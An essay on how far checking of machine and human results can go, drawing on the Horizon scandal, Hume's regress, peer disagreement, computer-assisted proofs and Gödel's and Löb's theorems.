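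If the system adds a persuasive explanation to every answer and the reviewer overrules only half as often, the reviewer corrects 25 wrong answers and wrongly overrules 45 right ones. Accuracy rises to 88%, but 75 wrong answers now stand instead of 50, so someone the machine has wrongly accused is worse off. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, so researchers need to measure both how many wrong answers reviewers accept and how many right answers they overrule.

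Explanations from one side may not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, a debate helped human judges but a single adviser didn't. The judges were choosing between statements about science and technology, not deciding criminal cases, but the result supports hearing from a disputed machine's critics as well as its defenders.

Horizon's defenders sometimes held to their view despite direct evidence against it. Some of Fujitsu's fault reports recorded that an engineer or a Post Office auditor had watched a problem occur and ruled out user error, but Fujitsu staff still blamed the user. Fraser called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

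### What makes a dispute decidable

Whoever decides a dispute needs the original inputs and a log of what the system did with them. The Lepton sub-postmaster could clear his name because the audit data still existed and someone looked at it. Capture's users may not be able to do the same, since few people keep business papers for more than 25 years.

Being able to rerun the case also helps. A sub-postmaster named Latif testified that he had transferred £2,000 between two terminals and that the money had vanished from Horizon. The Post Office answered that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. Repeating his steps on the same version of the software would have been a better test. But some Horizon faults appeared only when several conditions coincided, such as a lost connection and a user working at a certain speed, so a rerun without the error could not have proved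 that the first run was correct.

Rerunning a language model requires the same version, settings and input, including any documents the system added to the user's question. Even then, the answer may vary. A different answer shows that the model is inconsistent, but someone still has to check which answer is right.

Finally, somebody must have the power to investigate and change the result. On July 1, 2016, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. A manager called for an urgent review but told staff later that day to "stand down". Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for dropping the investigation.

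## Whether checking can ever end

An investigator who settles a dispute can make mistakes, and so can anyone who reviews the investigation. In "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that people who kept applying this reasoning would end up believing nothing.

### Hume's regress

Hume wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain, but that the people who apply them often make mistakes. Anyone who does a sum should therefore consider how often they have got similar sums wrong. Even an expert treats a new proof as only probable. The expert's confidence grows with each rereading, increases further when friends approve, and is highest once scholars everywhere accept the proof.

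Hume argued that even very short sums are not certain. He said one can shorten a long column of figures one number at a time, until only two are left, without finding a point where probability turns into certainty. If every single addition were certain, the total would be too, but nobody thinks the total of a long account is certain, because small chances of error add up.

Hume then applied the same reasoning to the correction. An estimate of one's own error rate is another judgment by the same fallible mind, so it needs its own correction, which needs another, without end. He thought each new doubt must reduce the original confidence, so infinitely many doubts would leave none, however strong the belief was at first and however small each reduction.

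### Where the argument fails

Suppose a person makes *n* judgments, each with a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten judgments, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. But an answer can be right even if some judgment about it is wrong. A person who overestimates their skill at arithmetic can still be right that 7 × 8 is 56.

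If *q* is the chance that a check was sound, the chance that the answer is right has two parts:

P(right) = P(right if the check was sound) × *q* + P(right if it was not) × (1 − *q*)

Multiplying 0.99 by itself for each level ignores the chance that a judgment is right even when the judgment above it is wrong. Suppose that at every level, a judgment is right 99% of the time if the one above it is right, and 50% of the time if the one above it is wrong. If the top judgment is certainly right, the answer just below it has a 99% chance of being right. Adding a level of doubt lowers this chance to 98.5%, and another lowers it to 98.3%. Each reduction is only about half the size of the one before, so with infinitely many levels the chance settles at about 98.0%. Hume's claim that nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions is therefore false.

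Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue that something does shrink to nothing in the repaired argument, but not what many readers took Hume to mean. In this example, both the chance that every judgment in the series is right and the influence of the most remote doubts shrink to nothing. With ten levels, switching the top judgment from certainly right to certainly wrong changes the answer by less than 0.1 percentage points.

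Often a further doubt doesn't lower the probability. Suppose a bookkeeper gets either 98% or 100% of sums right, and the two rates are equally likely. The chance that the next sum is right is the average, 99%, the same as for a bookkeeper who definitely gets 99% right. Doubting whether the two rates are equally likely changes this figure only if it shifts the average, and the shift could be upward. The uncertainty does matter when new evidence arrives, because a single mistake would show that the first bookkeeper's rate is 98% but wouldn't change the estimate for the second.

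A further check can also raise confidence, as rereading does for Hume's mathematician, if it passes right answers more often than wrong ones.

Millican (2018) says in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that many recent writers have defended Hume against the objection that repeated reflection need not lower the probability. Millican's own, more basic objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep reflecting in this way. A track record shows why this is plausible. If a bookkeeper's totals have matched the true ones 990 times in 1,000, the 1% error rate already includes slips in adding and checking, and every other cause of a wrong total. To doubt that rate, one needs a further reason, such as a sign that someone kept the record carelessly. People should still make Hume's first correction, because their confidence should reflect how often they make mistakes,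 but this doesn't oblige them to make all the others.

Hume didn't expect anyone to give up their beliefs. He wrote that nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and that after a round or two of doubt, the thinking becomes too strained to affect belief. He concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. His account explains why people stop checking but doesn't show that they are entitled to. And if reason never required the endless series of doubts, the fact that belief survives them is no evidence that belief is a feeling.

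### When two equals disagree

A second person's answer can give a specific reason for doubt, which Hume's later corrections lack. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works out in her head that each owes $43. Another, who has been right just as often on past evenings, gets $45. Neither is more tired or more confident than usual. Christensen argues that both should become less confident in their own answers and treat the two figures as about equally likely.

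The odds support him, because the two figures are equally likely to be right and can't both be, so neither has more than a 50% chance. The same would be true of figures from two machines with equal records.

Under Christensen's independence requirement, the diner who got $43 can't use her own answer as evidence that her friend is wrong. To decide who is more likely to have made the mistake, she has to set aside the reasoning in dispute and rely on other evidence, such as their past records. Before the meal, both diners would have agreed that if they got different answers, each was equally likely to be wrong. They also knew that each would find their own working convincing, so finding it convincing now is not new evidence. Similarly, if two watches of the same make and record show 4:10 and 4:20, wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

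In another version, the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks the first diner can then keep nearly all her confidence, because comparing a share with the whole bill is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has probably not made the comparison. The diner can know both without assuming that her own sum is right, so this need not breach the requirement, even though her reason for thinking her friend wrong is also her reason for rejecting $450.

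High confidence alone would not be enough, as Christensen shows with a lottery of a million tickets. Each ticket has three six-digit numbers, whose sum is entered in the draw. You add up the numbers on a friend's ticket and find that it lost, but your friend adds them up and finds that it won. Suppose each of you makes a mistake 1% of the time, and a mistaken sum has a one in a million chance of matching the winning number. If the ticket won, a one in a million event happened and you made a mistake. If it lost, your friend made a mistake that happened to give the winning number, which is about equally unlikely. Your confidence that the ticket lost should therefore fall from 99.9999% to about 50%.

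Some philosophers object that the disputed reasoning can itself contain evidence about who went wrong. In the earlier example, a price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. You are about to answer that it hasn't changed when you notice the catch. An equally able friend then tells you that the price hasn't changed. It seems reasonable to suspect that your friend made the mistake you nearly made, but you know about that mistake only from working on the problem. Independent evidence happens to be available here, since most of Chen and Rao's students made the same mistake. On an unfamiliar problem there may be no such study, and a strict independence requirement could then make you ignore a good clue.

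Thomas Kelly argued the opposing view in 2005, that a person who has weighed the evidence correctly may stand by the result, and that disagreement threatens it only if the other side has good reasons that the person overlooked. Christensen describes Kelly's argument from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. Kelly compared a world where philosophers are split with one where they have the same arguments but all happen to favor taking one box. He thought a student should be equally confident in both worlds, because the arguments are the same and the student in the second world can see that able people could have disagreed.

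Christensen replies that a possible disagreement shows only that people are fallible, which everyone already knows, while an actual one is evidence that somebody has made a mistake. If 17 expert mental calculators all got $45, it would be absurd for an ordinary diner to remain just as sure of $43, even if $43 were correct. He also imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose, then learns that she herself had earlier been given a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She must have the dose checked even if she is in the unaffected 1%, because she can't tell whether she is.

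Christensen admits that his view, oddly, can require someone to give up the conclusion that the original evidence best supports, which a perfect reasoner who knew she was perfect would never have to do. Kelly is right that the friend's opinion doesn't change what the figures on the bill add up to. But a rule that lets only the correct diner keep their answer is little use to the diners, because both think they are right. They can settle it by redoing the sum on paper.

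### Proofs that nobody can survey

Hume's mathematician gains confidence as other people approve the proof, but even a widely approved proof can be wrong. The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that no neighboring regions share a color. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recounts that Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879 and that Percy Heawood found a flaw in it 11 years later.

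Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976 with a computer. They listed more than 1,400 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth color would have to contain at least one of them. The computer then checked each arrangement and showed that such a map could not contain it. No person could check all of that work, and skeptics asked what would happen if a surge of electricity made the machine miss a case. A simpler proof in 1997, with 633 arrangements, and another in March 2026, with 8,202, also needed a computer.

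In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof had changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". Duede and Davey explain his reasoning in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. That is a claim about a piece of equipment, like the claim that a thermometer works, and only experience can support it. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem only as scientists know the result of an experiment, and not *a priori*, that is, without relying on observation.

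Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to be able to survey a proof to verify it, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof (quoted in the slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*). Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted Tymoczko's conclusion but denied that it was new, arguing that mathematics had always been empirical in some sense.

Tyler Burge gave a different answer in 1998, based on how mathematicians use memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step without first testing that memory, and her published proof doesn't include the premise that her memory is reliable. According to Burge, she is entitled to rely on memory unless she has a reason to doubt it, and her knowledge of the theorem is still a priori. He thought the same was true of Appel and Haken's reliance on their program,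 because it carried out their own method, only faster, and they understood what it was doing at each stage. They would have lost this entitlement if they had learned that the machine was faulty, but they didn't need to prove beforehand that it was sound.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge once held that a person could know something purely a priori from another person's word, but later came to regard this as a large mistake because the listener first has to perceive the words. A mathematician also has to see what a computer prints, so the same objection seems to count against calling knowledge from a printout purely a priori. This objection doesn't count against the rest of his view, that people may rely on memory or a well-understood program without first proving it reliable.

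Duede and Davey extend Burge's view to language models. Nobody can follow how a model arrives at a theorem, so its output is at best evidence based on a good track record, like the word of a genius whose explanations nobody understands. But if the model also writes a formal proof, and a program whose workings people understand checks every step, Duede and Davey think people can know the theorem a priori. They think this holds even if the proof is too long for anyone to read, as a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be.

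If a proof checker turned out to have a bug, Tymoczko and Burge would both want to know whether it affected the proof. When no bug has been reported, Tymoczko would still require evidence before trusting the machine, while Burge would require only that there be no reason for doubt. Burge's view also gives him an answer to Hume, because it lets a person use a faculty without first checking it, so the series of checks need never begin. But the Horizon cases showed that a lack of evidence against a machine means little when somebody is withholding the fault reports.

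### What a system can prove about itself

One might hope to end the series of checks with a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that proves itself trustworthy. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that this is impossible for the systems mathematicians normally use. His second incompleteness theorem applies to a system if:

- a program could list all its axioms
- it can prove enough basic arithmetic to reason about its own proofs
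- it is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation

No such system can prove its own consistency. (This assumes that the statement of consistency defines "provable" in the standard way. Logicians have devised artificial definitions for which the theorem fails.)

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955, for systems that meet the first two conditions. Let *P* be any statement. If the system can prove "if *P* is provable here, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. The argument uses a method of Gödel's for constructing a sentence *S* that the system can prove equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". It then runs as follows:

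1. From a proof of *S*, the system could get a proof of "if *S* is provable, then *P*". It could also prove that *S* is provable, by checking the proof it had. Together these would give it a proof of *P*. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *P* is provable".
2. By assumption, it also proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Combining the two gives "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
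3. That is equivalent to *S*, so the system has now proved *S*.
4. Since it has a proof of *S*, it can prove that *S* is provable. With step 2, this gives *P*.

Gödel's theorem follows if *P* is a false statement such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1.

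A system therefore can't prove in general that its future proofs will be correct. If Lean's logic could prove that any Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture would be correct, it could prove the conjecture itself, without anyone studying the numbers.

Neither of Gödel's theorems prevents a sound check of a particular answer. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that 62 × 79 is 4898 and not 4858. The standard axioms for whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, can't prove that all of those axioms together are consistent, but they can prove that any finite selection of them is, and a single proof uses only a finite selection.

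A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence that it is consistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including "this system is consistent". By Gödel's theorem, if a program can list a system's axioms and the system includes enough arithmetic, it can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. A system's proof of its own inconsistency is no more reliable. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" produces another consistent system, which proves that it is itself inconsistent.

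A useful guarantee has to come from outside the system. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that Peano arithmetic can't prove. The soundness proofs for proof checkers also need an outside assumption, and the one for con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. A stronger theory could prove this assumption, but its own consistency would then be open to question. Mathematicians stop at set theory because they have worked with its standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. This track record is the same kind of evidence that Hume asked people to consult before trusting a sum.
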